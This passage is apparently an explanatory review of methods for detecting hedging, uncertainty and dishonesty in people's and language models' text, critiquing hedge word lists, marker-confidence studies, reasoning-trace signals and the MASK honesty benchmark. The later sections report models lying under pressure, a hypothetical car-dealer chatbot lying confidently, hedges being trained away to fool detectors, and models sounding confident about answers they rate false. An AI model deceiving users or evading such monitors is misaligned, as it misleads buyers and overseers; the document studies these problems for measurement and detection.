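| Hedging | 0.007 | 0.013 |

Negative sentences were slightly more likely to be emphatic and no more likely to be hedged. The standard errors of these averages are only about 0.03 to 0.04, so the link with emphasis is probably not due to chance. The two models gave similar results, which are closer to what the word lists found, though much weaker. Chen, however, presents the check as confirmation that negative speech goes with hedging, because the models agree.

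The monthly and sentence-level results could both be true. In a month of bad economic news, a speaker might give blunt warnings about debt and cautious predictions about interest rates. That month would have more negative sentences and more hedged ones, even though the speaker hedged none of the warnings. The monthly correlations therefore don't show that people hedge their negative statements.

No human labelled any of the sentences, so the 223 disagreements can't all be counted as mistakes by the list. Some may also come from the way Chen compared the methods, which counted a sentence as certain if it had even one booster, however many hedges it also had. One of the five examples begins "You have a certain body and maybe you can get more muscular". Chen writes that the list ignores "maybe", but the word is in the paper's printed list of hedges. The program would have found two boosters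 and two hedges in the full sentence, so its counts don't indicate certainty.

The individual examples are still convincing, because any reader can see that "never absolutely totally confident" doesn't express certainty. They are good evidence that researchers shouldn't trust a list like Chen's without checking its matches. But there isn't enough support for Chen's broader claim that lists systematically reverse the real relationship between negativity and confidence.

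### Rules for negation and grammar

The choice of list and rules makes a large difference to these errors, though Chen argues that any method that counts words will make them. Chen's program reverses negated words such as "not stable" when it measures how positive or negative a text is, but Chen describes no such rule for boosters. The shorter list and three-word negation rule from *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* would find no boosters in Chen's five examples as quoted, because the rule excludes "absolutely", which comes right after "never", and the list doesn't include "certain", "clear", "everyone" or "everything".

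The shorter list still misses most of the doubt, including "sort of", "almost" and "I think". The only hedge it matches in the five examples is "maybe", so the other four would score as neutral, which is better than scoring them as confident.

Other researchers have written grammatical rules to separate the senses of a word. Ulinski, Benjamin and Hirschberg wrote such rules for many of the 117 terms on their list. A program first works out how the words in a sentence relate to each other, and then applies rules like these:

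| Term | Rule | Hedge | Not a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sure" | A hedge only if negated | "I'm not sure what the exact numbers are" | "He is sure she will turn up" |
| "rather" | Not a hedge before "than" | "behaving rather strangely" | "indifferent rather than angry" |
| "likely" | Not a hedge if it describes a noun | "We will likely stay home" | "a fine, likely young man" |

The rule for "likely" correctly rejects the old-fashioned phrase about the young man, but it also wrongly rejects "The likely cause is a loose cable", which expresses doubt.

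Ulinski and colleagues tested whether hedges helped a program to recognise how committed forum writers were to their statements. They measured success with the F-measure, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) and has a maximum of 100 if both are percentages:

F = 2PR / (P + R)

| Type of belief | No hedge information | Plain list | List with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tentative | 23.7 | 26.0 | 30.4 |
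| Reported from someone else | 23.3 | 25.1 | 27.4 |
| All types | 67.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

The rules helped more than the plain list did, especially for tentative beliefs, but even with them the program found only 22% of the tentative beliefs and 24% of the reported ones. The researchers acknowledge that it is often hard to write a simple rule that separates hedges from other uses.

Islam, Xiao and Mercer (2020) extended these rules in *A Lexicon-Based Approach for Detecting Hedges in Informal Text* and tested them against human labels. They used eight interviews with survivors of the Rwandan genocide, because people often hedge to avoid a painful question. Their program uses 76 hedge words, a list of conversational phrases such as "I mean", and a list of boosters. It counts a booster after "not" or "without" as a hedge, so it scores "I'm not sure" correctly but gets "never absolutely" wrong.

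Three researchers labelled 3,000 sentences from the interviews. At least two of them considered 247 sentences hedged, and at least one considered 604 hedged. The program's performance depends heavily on which of these standards applies:

| A sentence is hedged if | Hedged sentences | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two people say so | 247 | 32.1% | 88.3% |
| At least one person says so | 604 | 57.6% | 64.9% |

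By these figures, the program flagged about 680 sentences. The majority agreed with about 220 of these, nobody saw a hedge in about 290, and only one person saw a hedge in the remaining 170 or so. So some of the apparent errors come from people disagreeing about what counts as a hedge, which no rule can fix.

The test doesn't show how much the rules helped, because the paper gives no results for the same list without them. The researchers also chose one of the program's settings because it gave the highest F-measure. If they chose it using the same 3,000 sentences, the results are slightly too favourable.

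Some of the rules are questionable. "Should" counts as a hedge unless it belongs to a phrase like "should have been", so one of the paper's examples of a hedge is "the message that should be sent to people who label others". That speaker is expressing an obligation and doesn't sound doubtful. "Think" doesn't count as a hedge if the next word is tagged as a preposition, which is meant to exclude "think about your children". But the standard English tag set gives the same tag to "that" in "I think that". As printed, the rule would reject "I think that every survivor's story must be heard", which the paper itself presents as an example of hedging.

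### Asking people which sense is meant

To identify the sense of each match, Ulinski and Hirschberg showed workers on the website Amazon Mechanical Turk a sentence with one word highlighted and had them choose between two definitions of it. For "suppose", the hedging definition was "to believe or assume as true" and the other was "to be expected or designed". The workers didn't need to know which definition was the hedge, and the researchers avoided the word "hedge" because many people don't know it.

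Five workers judged each of the 20,683 matches, and the majority decided the label. The workers agreed with each other 92.89% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.751. The researchers also labelled two random examples of each term and settled their disagreements. The workers' majority label matched theirs on all but seven examples (96.65%).

This accuracy gives every term the same weight, so the two examples of "about" count as much as those of a rare term. Some terms were also easy. For 34 of the 117, the only alternative to the hedging meaning was "Other", because other meanings were extremely rare. The researchers agreed on only one of the two examples for 11 terms. Accuracy across all matches could be lower if the difficult terms are also the common ones.

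Choosing between two short definitions works well for words with clearly different senses, but less well when the difference depends on a small change in grammar. Ulinski and Hirschberg consider "I heard that there was an arrest" a hedge but "I heard about the arrest" a plain statement. They found the distinction too subtle for this method in the case of "hear", "read" and "say".

Attribution errors also remain, because the definitions don't distinguish the speaker's beliefs from other people's. The hedge definition of "think" includes the example "John doesn't think he will win the election", but the doubt is John's, and the speaker may be certain that John will win.

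Crowdsourcing can't find unlisted expressions either, because workers see only words that are already on the list. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* avoids this problem by using Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to extract the markers. On 300 samples that the researchers labelled by hand, its precision was 0.97 and its recall was 1.0. However, the models that wrote the answers were told to use at most one marker per sentence, which probably made the markers easier to find than in ordinary text.

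### Lists in a new domain

Researchers can reduce errors by fitting a list to the kind of text they study, but the list may then work badly on other kinds. Choi, Tan and colleagues (2012) ran into this problem in *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates*, when they tried to find out whether supporters or opponents of genetically modified crops write in a more scientific style. Some scholars consider hedging typical of scientific writing, so the researchers collected 648 scientific abstracts and 928 newspaper articles about the crops to check first whether scientists hedge more than journalists.

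Their program was a trained classifier, but it resembled a word list because it relied on how often known hedge phrases occurred. They trained it on biology papers, Wikipedia articles or both, using texts from a 2010 competition in which annotators had marked the hedges. They tested it on 153 sentences about modified crops.

| Training texts | F-measure on similar texts | F-measure on texts about modified crops |
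|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.8 | 60 |
| Wikipedia | 69.6 | 45 |
| Both | 72.0 | 34 |

Even the best version did much worse on the new subject. The real drop may be larger, because the 153 sentences were those on which two annotators agreed. They disagreed, for example, about a sentence that described cassava production as having increased "more than threefold", which one of them considered uncertain.

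Adding more phrases made the program worse. The version trained on both collections had 93% recall but only 21% precision. The annotators of the Wikipedia articles marked vague language, such as "some of schumann's best choral writing", as well as doubt. The program also used two- and three-word pieces of such phrases, which can occur in sentences that express no doubt.

The errors also varied with sentence length. Sentences that the best version wrongly flagged averaged 35 words, compared with 22 for the hedged sentences it missed. This matters for comparing the newspaper articles with the abstracts because sentences in the articles were about two and a half words longer on average.

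The answer to the research question then depended on which version of the program was used. The version trained on biology found uncertainty in 19% of newspaper sentences and 16% of sentences from abstracts, a significant difference. After the researchers adjusted it to fit the 153 sentences, the figures were 14% and 15%, and the difference was not significant. Because of these errors, Choi and colleagues drew no firm conclusion about who hedges more.

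Quensel, Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Investigating Subjective Factors of Argument Strength*, combined several earlier lists, including those of Islam and Ulinski, into one adapted to online arguments. It includes abbreviations such as "AFAIK" ("as far as I know"), which lists based on academic prose would miss. The researchers found that hedges were associated with lower ratings for short debate arguments but with more success at changing people's minds on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView.

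However, they don't report comparing the hedge counts with human labels, and one of their examples suggests that some counts may be wrong. In an argument about flu vaccination, the program counts "should" as a hedge twice in "they should be mandatory because I should have a right", although the writer is stating a position.

*Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations* (2024) also uses a borrowed list: it counts the hedge words from Islam and colleagues in a model's response and treats a higher count as a sign of more uncertainty. The count isn't meant to be a perfect measure of hedging. But their list was made for interviews with genocide survivors and includes words that people use to avoid painful questions. A chatbot may use the same words to be polite or to describe how often something happens. For example, a chatbot that writes "Trains usually leave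 at nine" has used the listed word "usually", but it may be completely sure of the timetable.

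## Does a hedge show that the model is uncertain?

Even if a program interpreted every match correctly, a hedge would show only that the model had worded its answer doubtfully. Researchers have compared hedges with whether the answer is right and with how confident the model is internally. These can differ. A model that has learned a false date may repeat it confidently every time it is asked. A model may also guess between two dates and happen to give the right one. If it then writes "I think it was 1964", the hedge matches its low internal confidence but would wrongly flag a correct answer for anyone looking for errors.

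### Hedges in right and wrong answers

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five downloadable models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once without the detail that identifies its subject. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models were gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B and two of Google's Gemma models. The prompt asked for accurate and concise answers and didn't mention doubt, so any hedging was unprompted.

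Two people coded the wording by hand instead of using a word list. They labelled an answer "hedged" if it used words like "I think" or "might", and "assertive" if it used words like "definitely". They labelled all other answers "qualified", including plain statements and answers with weak hedges like "likely".

The models attempted an answer 1,169 times and got about 44% wrong. They hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. These percentages imply roughly the following counts:

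| | Wrong | Right | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 128 | 72 | 200 | 64% |
| Not hedged | 390 | 579 | 969 | 40% |
| Total | 518 | 651 | 1,169 | 44% |

A hedged answer was clearly riskier than an unhedged one. But 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge, and more than a third of the hedged answers were right. Somebody who used hedges to detect errors would have a precision of 0.64 and a recall of only 0.25. For a yes-or-no flag like this one, the AUC depends only on how often each kind of answer has a hedge:

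AUC = 0.5 + (share of wrong answers hedged − share of right answers hedged) / 2

This gives 0.5 + (0.247 − 0.111) / 2 ≈ 0.57. Sadi and colleagues report 0.56 for their three-level code, so separating assertive answers from plain ones didn't help.

A model that answers "Of which tribe was this chief?" has to guess which chief the user means. The models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time. When they answered the incomplete questions, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for the full ones. Yet they hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to full ones, which wasn't a significant difference. They hedged 16.4% of their right answers to incomplete questions, compared with 8.2% for full ones. Those extra hedges on right answers make hedging look worse as a sign of error, but a model that has guessed whom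 the question is about has good reason to hedge even if it guessed right.

These figures depend on how the answers were coded. "It was likely 1964" counts as unhedged here but would match most lists of hedges, so a word list might find hedges in more than a quarter of the wrong answers. The two raters at first agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.498. After rereading the definitions and scoring the answers again, they agreed on all 359 that both had scored. Other readers might still separate hedged from unhedged answers differently.

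The raters had also marked many requests for clarification, such as "I'm not sure which team you're referring to", as wrong answers. The researchers reclassified 247 replies as abstentions. A program would find "I'm not sure" in a request like this even though the model hasn't offered an answer. If researchers leave such replies in their data as errors, hedges will seem to predict wrong answers better than they do.

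The results may not carry over to models that reason at length, because the researchers switched reasoning off or used the lowest setting available. Fourteen questions also referred to answer options that the models never saw, which raised the error rate.

### Marker confidence

A marker could be useful even if a model means something unusual by it. Suppose that a model's answers are right 65% of the time when it says "fairly certain". A user who knows this can read the phrase as 65%, whatever it would mean coming from a person. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, call this percentage marker confidence. For a marker W, a dataset D and a model M, it is

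Conf(W, D, M) = (correct answers containing W) / (all answers containing W)

In one example, GPT-4o used "fairly certain" in 31 answers to a set of yes-or-no questions, and 20 of them were right, so the marker confidence is about 64.5%. This figure is rough because there are so few answers, and its 95% confidence interval is about 47% to 79%.

The researchers tested seven models on seven datasets covering general knowledge, mathematics, medicine and law. Every question was yes-or-no or multiple-choice, and the prompt told the model to include exactly one marker to reflect its confidence. The results therefore describe markers that models produce on request, which they might not use in ordinary conversation.

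For each marker, the researchers measured accuracy on one set of questions and used it to predict accuracy on other questions. They then calculated the calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy. For comparison, they prompted the models for a numerical confidence score.

| Source of the prediction | Average calibration error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Marker, same dataset | 8.2 |
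| Marker, different dataset | 17.7 |
| Number stated by the model | 16.6 |

A marker's accuracy on one dataset was a poor guide to its accuracy on another. Markers were better calibrated within a dataset, but this doesn't show that they are informative. Ignoring the markers and predicting the dataset's average accuracy for every answer would also give a low calibration error, without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

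Some of the change between datasets is simple arithmetic. Suppose that a model always hedges 24.7% of its wrong answers and 11.1% of its right ones, as in *Wrong with Confidence*, but some datasets are harder than others:

| Answers wrong overall | Hedged answers that are right | Unhedged answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 91% |
| 44% | 36% | 60% |
| 80% | 10% | 23% |

The model hedges the same way in every row, yet the marker confidence of a hedge falls from 80% to 10%. Liu and colleagues similarly found that marker confidence rose and fell with a model's overall accuracy on a dataset, with an average correlation of 0.76.

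The order of the markers also changed, which difficulty alone can't explain. If a model used markers the same way on every dataset, a marker that went with higher accuracy than another on an easy dataset would also do so on a hard one. But the average correlation between rankings on different datasets was only 0.21, and the best model reached 0.37. Some of the disorder must be due to chance, because the analysis included markers that occurred as few as ten times. However, the average was still 0.21 when the researchers kept only markers that occurred at least 100 times, so the models probably did use markers differently from one subject to another.

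Liu and colleagues also criticise the models because markers with a confidence below 10% appeared in only 4 of the 49 combinations of model and dataset. This is a strange standard for these questions, because a model that guessed at random would be right half the time on the yes-or-no questions and at least a fifth of the time on the others. Even a marker that a model used only when guessing at random would therefore have a confidence well above 10%.

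The more accurate models used markers more consistently. Across the seven models, accuracy correlated at −0.88 with how much marker confidence varied between datasets. All seven models are now old, and newer ones may be more consistent.

### Marker internal confidence

*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* compares markers with what the model itself would say again, regardless of whether it is right. The researchers tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. For each answer, they had the model answer the same question several more times, and an LLM judge checked whether the new answers contradicted each sentence of the original. The model's confidence in a sentence is

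confidence = 1 − (contradicting answers / all new answers)

If 5 of 20 new answers contradict "I think it was 1964", the model's confidence in that sentence is 0.75. Marker internal confidence is the average confidence over all sentences with the same marker. If the model also wrote "I think" in two other sentences, with confidences of 0.55 and 0.80, the value for "I think" would be 0.70.

The study has seven measures of how stable and distinct these values are. Two of them use the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

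| What it measures | Range across the 13 models |
|---|---|
| Average error in predicting confidence, same dataset | 0.08 to 0.16 |
| Average error in predicting confidence, different dataset | 0.12 to 0.29 |
| Variation in a marker's value between datasets | 0.11 to 0.40 |
| Variation between markers within a dataset | 0.08 to 0.29 |
| Correlation between marker rankings on different datasets | 0.32 to 0.90 |
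| Correlation of markers' values with accuracy across datasets | 0.07 to 0.70 |
| Correlation of markers' values with how well wording, as people read it, fits confidence | −0.66 to 0.68 |

As with accuracy, a marker's value transferred better to new questions from the same dataset than to a different dataset. A model's confidence in single sentences could be anywhere from 0 to 1, but the average values for different markers differed little, so a change from "possibly" to "probably" showed little about how sure the model was.

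The rankings look much more stable between datasets than those for accuracy, with a correlation of at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models. However, the researchers counted the absence of a hedge as a marker. When they left it out, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, although it hardly changed for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. The stability came mostly from the difference between hedging and not hedging.

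That supports using ordinary word lists, which make only this distinction. It also suggests that a graded list may add little for estimating a model's internal confidence.

### Consistent use and human-like use

A model can use a marker consistently but differently from people. For example, a model might write "perhaps" only when about 90% of its repeated answers agree. Most readers would think it was much less sure, but a researcher who had measured how the model uses the word could interpret it as 90% and would usually be right.

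A model's confidence might instead average 50% when it writes "perhaps", which is closer to what readers expect. But if its confidence is 20% on medical questions and 80% on history questions, its use of the word is human-like only on average, and no single translation of "perhaps" into a confidence level will work for both topics.

Reader experiments measure only whether a model's wording sounds right to people, while marker confidence and marker internal confidence measure only whether the model uses each marker consistently. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* found that models had problems with both. In the models it examined most closely, the gap between a model's confidence and what people would infer from its wording tended to be widest for markers the model used when its confidence was high. For example, a model might write "probably"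 before an answer that it would repeat almost every time.

A prompt that brings models' wording closer to what people would expect from their confidence doesn't necessarily make the values of different markers more distinct. The researchers tested a prompt that had improved wording in this way in earlier work, which tells a model that it has good access to its own uncertainty. In all four models tested, it made the markers' values more alike. The coefficient of variation between markers fell from 0.29 to 0.13 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.22 to 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

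### Hedges in short explanations

Models may also reveal doubt in the reasons they give for an answer. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro label what mathematics teachers were doing in lesson transcripts, such as restating a student's words or pressing a student for reasoning. The models also wrote a short explanation for each label. The researchers compared the labels with those of trained educators and used LIWC to count words in 30,300 explanations.

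Explanations of wrong labels contained more tentative words, such as "might" and "could", and were five times more likely to rely on hedging, according to the abstract. They also contained more words such as "think" and "realize". Causal words such as "because" were more common in explanations of correct labels, at 0.18 per 100 words compared with 0.12 for wrong labels.

An average difference may reveal little about a single text. For example, at a rate of 0.18 causal words per 100 words, fewer than 4% of 20-word explanations would contain a causal word.

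The hedging result may also reflect what the teachers and students were talking about. As an example of uncertainty in a wrong explanation, the researchers quote Gemini describing a student's suggestion that a measurement "might not be the whole volume because the object is floating". They treat "might not be" as a sign of speculation, but the phrase expresses doubt about the volume of a floating object, not about the label. The sentence also contains "because", which was more typical of correct explanations.

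The study's main result, an overall F-measure of 0.83 for predicting whether a label was correct, comes from a classifier trained on all the words in the explanations except very common ones, not just hedges. The classifier could learn, for instance, that "verbatim" usually goes with a correct label of "restating". Its other published results imply that one of the two outcomes made up about 54% of cases, so a program that always predicted that outcome would reach an F-measure of about 0.70.

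A model writes these explanations to justify a label. Ahtisham and colleagues don't assume that the explanations describe how the model chose the label.

### Hedges in reasoning traces

A reasoning trace gives a model more room to express doubt than a short explanation does. In *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains*, Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2025) studied traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They used 4,428 mathematics problems from Omni-MATH and 2,088 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many subjects and was far too hard for these models. They calculated the share of each trace's sentences that contained at least one hedge from their list. The table shows how this share correlated with accuracy.

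| | Omni-MATH | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1: accuracy | 72.5% | 8.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1: correlation with hedging | −0.24 | −0.10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet: accuracy | 69.1% | 9.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet: correlation with hedging | −0.14 | −0.04 |

Traces with more hedging were less likely to end in a right answer, but the relationship was weak, and for Claude on the harder questions it wasn't significant. The strongest correlation was −0.24, for DeepSeek-R1. Squaring it shows that hedging accounted for only about 6% of the variation in whether the model was right.

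The difference between the two collections is much clearer. About 10% of sentences in a typical Omni-MATH trace had a hedge, compared with about 20% in a typical Humanity's Last Exam trace. Difficulty is one likely reason. Subject matter may be another, since a line of algebra is unlikely to contain a word like "possibly".

The researchers also looked for individual words that were associated with errors in both models and both collections. They found "likely" and "possibly" from their list of hedges, as well as "guess", "stuck" and "hard", which weren't on it. The list also included "should", "rather" and "essentially", which often don't express doubt. A list based on these results might predict errors better.

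However, the researchers checked only whether a word appeared anywhere in a trace, and a long trace is more likely to contain any given word. Long traces were also less accurate on Omni-MATH, where DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell by about 6 percentage points for every extra 1,000 words. A word like "stuck" could therefore predict errors partly because it is more likely to appear in long traces.

*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compares right and wrong attempts while controlling for the length of the trace, the model and the question. On the H-ARC visual puzzles, wrong attempts had about 0.44 more hedges per 1,000 characters than right ones, a significant difference. Harder puzzles don't explain this difference, because the analysis controls for the question. On the Cortes tasks, the estimated difference was in the same direction but too imprecise to be significant. The rate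 at which models corrected themselves didn't differ significantly between right and wrong attempts on either set.

### "Wait" and "but"

Words like "wait" make a model seem to be having second thoughts. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tested whether such words occur mainly before the model has settled on an answer. They used gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B-A4B-it on problems in mathematics, logic and science.

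They cut each trace off after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on. Each time, they added words that made the model answer at once, such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and recorded the model's answer and the probability it gave to the start of that answer. If pᵢ is this probability after sentence i, the "commitment boundary" is the sentence with the largest increase:

i\* = the sentence i for which pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁ is largest

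Suppose the probability after four successive sentences is 0.20, 0.25, 0.90 and 0.92. The third sentence is the boundary, because it raises the probability the most, by 0.65. In the real traces, the change was also usually abrupt. For gpt-oss-20b on one set of mathematics problems, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

The answer often settled long before the trace ended. Gemma's answer settled after only 13% to 23% of its trace, depending on the problems, and gpt-oss-20b's after 43% to 68%. The models kept hedging and checking after that point. "Wait" and "but" were among the most common signs of deliberation both before and after it, and no tracked word shifted in the same direction in all three models. "Let's" was somewhat more common before the answer settled in two of them.

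This comparison covered only the first three words of each sentence, because a word like "wait" or "actually" is much more likely to mark a new thought if it opens a sentence. A program that searched whole sentences would count "The passengers have to wait ten minutes" as a change of mind, along with "Wait, that can't be right." The rule improves precision but lowers recall somewhat, because it misses sentences such as "That gives us 12, but wait, we forgot the zero."

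A "wait" after the boundary may still mark a real check, just as people who add up a bill twice and get the same total have still checked it. The researchers warn that the later text may have functions they didn't measure. Their sample also leaves out problems that a model could solve without a reasoning trace.

The researchers tested whether the later text matters by altering numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces for competition problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, the final answer stayed the same in 95% of cases, compared with 61% when they changed 20% of the numbers before it. This comparison is biased towards making the later text look unimportant, because the model still had all of the earlier, correct reasoning in the first test but had no text from beyond the boundary in the second. The later text also had some effect on the answer, which stayed the same in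 only 72% of cases when the researchers changed half of the later numbers.

These results cast doubt on treating "wait" as a sign that a model needs a larger model's help. Zhao and colleagues use hesitation phrases this way to decide when to switch to a larger model, but some of those switches may come when the small model's answer is already settled.

### From averages to single answers

Hedging can reveal which of two large sets of answers has more errors and still be a poor guide to any one answer. Suppose that a model hedges at the rates found in *Wrong with Confidence* and gives 1,000 answers to each of two sets of questions:

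| | Easier set | Harder set |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are wrong | 20% | 60% |
| Answers with a hedge | 138 | 193 |
| Hedged answers that are right | 64% | 23% |
| Unhedged answers that are right | 82% | 44% |

The harder set has 55 more hedged answers, too many to be chance, so counting hedges correctly identifies the set with more errors. But a hedged answer from the easier set is right 64% of the time, while an unhedged answer from the harder set is right only 44% of the time. Someone who chose the unhedged answer because it sounded more confident would usually do worse.

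The example assumes that the model hedges in the same way on both sets. The studies of individual markers make this doubtful if the sets are about different subjects. The assumption is even less safe for two different models, since one may simply have a more cautious style.

Hedges can be more useful for single answers if the program also reads the reasoning trace. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, tested seven models on three sets of multiple-choice questions. They built a separate list for each model from 90 of its traces. A program collected words and short phrases that occurred in at least nine of those traces, then used word vectors to sort them into hedges, such as "maybe", and signs of checking, such as "let me check". It discarded phrases that were not clearly one or the other.

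When a trace had no hedge, the answer was right 96.1% of the time. This contrasts with the results for hedges in short answers. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the study's published totals.

| | Short answers, Sadi and colleagues | Reasoning traces, Pandey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong overall | 44% | about 20% |
| Wrong if hedged | 64% | about 25% |
| Wrong if not hedged | 40% | 4% |
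| Wrong answers that had a hedge | 25% | about 95% |

A hedge in a trace is only weak evidence that the answer is wrong, since about three-quarters of the answers with a hedge in the trace were right. The absence of hedges is more informative. One likely reason is that nearly all long texts contain a hedge somewhere, so a trace without any is probably short and the question easy. But only about a quarter of the traces had no hedges, so their absence can't help in judging most answers.

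To rank the remaining answers, the researchers divided the number of hedges by the number of checking phrases plus one:

hedge-to-verify ratio = hedges / (checking phrases + 1)

A trace with six hedges scores 2 if it has two checking phrases and 1 if it has five. The idea is that doubt matters less if the model goes on to check its work. The ratio had an average AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.70 for the length of the trace and 0.75 for asking the model how confident it was. Combining the ratio with the model's stated confidence raised the AUC to 0.79.

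The researchers checked the 54 answers that were marked wrong and had no hedge in their traces. They concluded that only 8 were real mistakes and attributed the rest to faulty answer keys, formatting and ambiguous questions. Their corrected accuracy of 99.4% is probably too high, because they didn't look for similar faults among the answers marked right, some of which may have matched a wrong key.

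The method also depends on how much of a model's reasoning the developer lets users see. Claude, Grok and Gemini provided only summaries. More than half of Claude's summaries had no hedge, and 98.1% of the answers that went with them were right. Only 7 of Gemini's 775 summaries had no hedge, and 4 of those 7 answers were right.

Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested what happens if a model's style changes. A developer who trained a model to sound more decisive could remove the hedges from its traces without making its answers more accurate. The program would then accept many more wrong answers, because it would still treat a trace without hedges as a sign that the answer was right.

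## Can a word list detect dishonesty?

A word list can't distinguish a lie from a sincere statement if both use the same words. People use some kinds of words more or less often when they lie, but the differences are small and vary with the topic. Lists are better at finding statements such as "I don't know", although a model can say this about something it knows.

### Four answers to one question

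Suppose a buyer asks a car dealer's chatbot whether a used car has ever been in an accident. The table shows four invented answers, scored with the lists and rules from *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*.

| Type of answer | What the model believes | Answer | Hedges | Boosters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere assertion | There was no accident | "It has definitely never been in an accident." | 0 | 1 |
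| Sincere hedge | There may have been an accident | "It might have been in an accident, but I'm not sure." | 1 | 0 |
| Confident lie | There was an accident | "It has definitely never been in an accident." | 0 | 1 |
| Feigned doubt | There was an accident | "It might have been in an accident, but I'm not sure." | 1 | 0 |

The list separates the hedged answers from the assertive ones, but it can't distinguish the sincere assertion from the lie, or the sincere hedge from the feigned doubt, because the wording in each pair is identical. A buyer who treated hedges as a warning sign would distrust the sincere hedge and accept the lie. Adding entries to the list wouldn't help, and neither would any other method that uses only the text of the answer, including scores for belief-speaking and fact-speaking.

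Most real lies aren't worded exactly like a sincere answer, so a word list could still detect dishonesty better than chance over many texts. To test this, researchers first have to know which texts are dishonest.

### Comparing statements with beliefs

In *The MASK Benchmark*, researchers look for lies by asking a model about the same fact with and without pressure to lie. They use 1,500 test cases about checkable facts, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. Each test has three steps:

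1. A prompt written by a person gives the model a reason to say something false. For example, it might ask for a press statement from an organisation that the truth would embarrass.
2. The researchers ask the model about the fact three times in neutral terms. If it's a yes-or-no matter, they add two indirect questions. The model counts as having a belief only if its answers are consistent.
3. An LLM judge identifies the claim that each response makes, and a program compares the claims.

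If S is the model's statement under pressure and B is its belief, the model lies when it makes a clear statement and S ≠ B. The honesty score is

honesty = 1 − (lies / all test cases)

The score doesn't depend on whether B is true. The researchers measure accuracy separately, by comparing B with the facts.

In early 2025, the share of cases in which a model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. Newer models have since replaced all of these. The honesty score also overstates honesty, because it counts evading the question or having no consistent belief as honest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.4%, but no model in the main comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases.

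Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but lower honesty scores (rank correlations with computing power of 0.87 and −0.60). Part of the drop in scores could come from the scoring method. Larger models hold consistent beliefs more often, and a model without a consistent belief can't be counted as lying.

The researchers labelled every step of the judge's work by hand for 150 examples. Their final verdicts matched the judge's in 86.4% of cases, so about 20 differed. They also asked GPT-4o about its earlier answers in a way meant to remove the pressure to lie. Its reports of having lied matched the benchmark's verdicts 83.6% of the time.

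The test would catch the confident lie about the car but probably not the feigned doubt. The judge treats noncommittal wording such as "some people say" as making no clear claim, so "It might have been in an accident, but I'm not sure" would probably count as evasion. The researchers deliberately limit the benchmark to explicit falsehoods and exclude deception by withholding information.

### Can researchers know what a model believes?

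A common objection is that language models may not have beliefs, in which case they can't lie. The benchmark avoids this dispute by treating consistent answers as a belief.

Consistent answers are still imperfect evidence of belief. If a developer trained a model to deny a fact whenever anyone asked about it, the model would give the same false answer under pressure and in neutral conditions. The benchmark would record an inaccurate belief, even if other behaviour showed that the model had the correct information.

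It is also debatable whether every contradiction is a lie. A model that writes a misleading press statement because a user asked for one might be following instructions without trying to deceive anyone. The researchers reduce this problem by leaving out obvious fiction and choosing situations where someone could plausibly use the text to mislead. But they build the intention to mislead into the scenarios rather than testing for it in each response. A skeptic could therefore accept that the model contradicted its neutral answer but not that it lied.

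### Do deceptive answers sound more confident?

A model can sound confident about a claim that it rates as probably false. *Confidently Deceptive* examines this by asking models to give each of their answers two ratings from 0 to 1. "Commitment" is how firmly the model could defend the answer if challenged, and "belief" is how likely the answer is to be factually correct.

The main experiments used Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash. The questions came from MASK, DeceptionBench (in which models face conflicting motives) and ThoughtCrime (which presents ethical choices). Some prompts asked for false answers, while others set up situations that could lead a model to deceive without being asked to.

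GPT-5-Nano then served as a monitor, an LLM judge that labels answers as deceptive or not. It saw the question, the model's reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, but not the two ratings. Its instructions told it not to infer deception solely from confident or persuasive wording. These were Qwen's average ratings on MASK questions when the prompt didn't ask for a false answer:

| Monitor's label | Commitment | Belief |
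|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Not deceptive | 0.63 | 0.71 |

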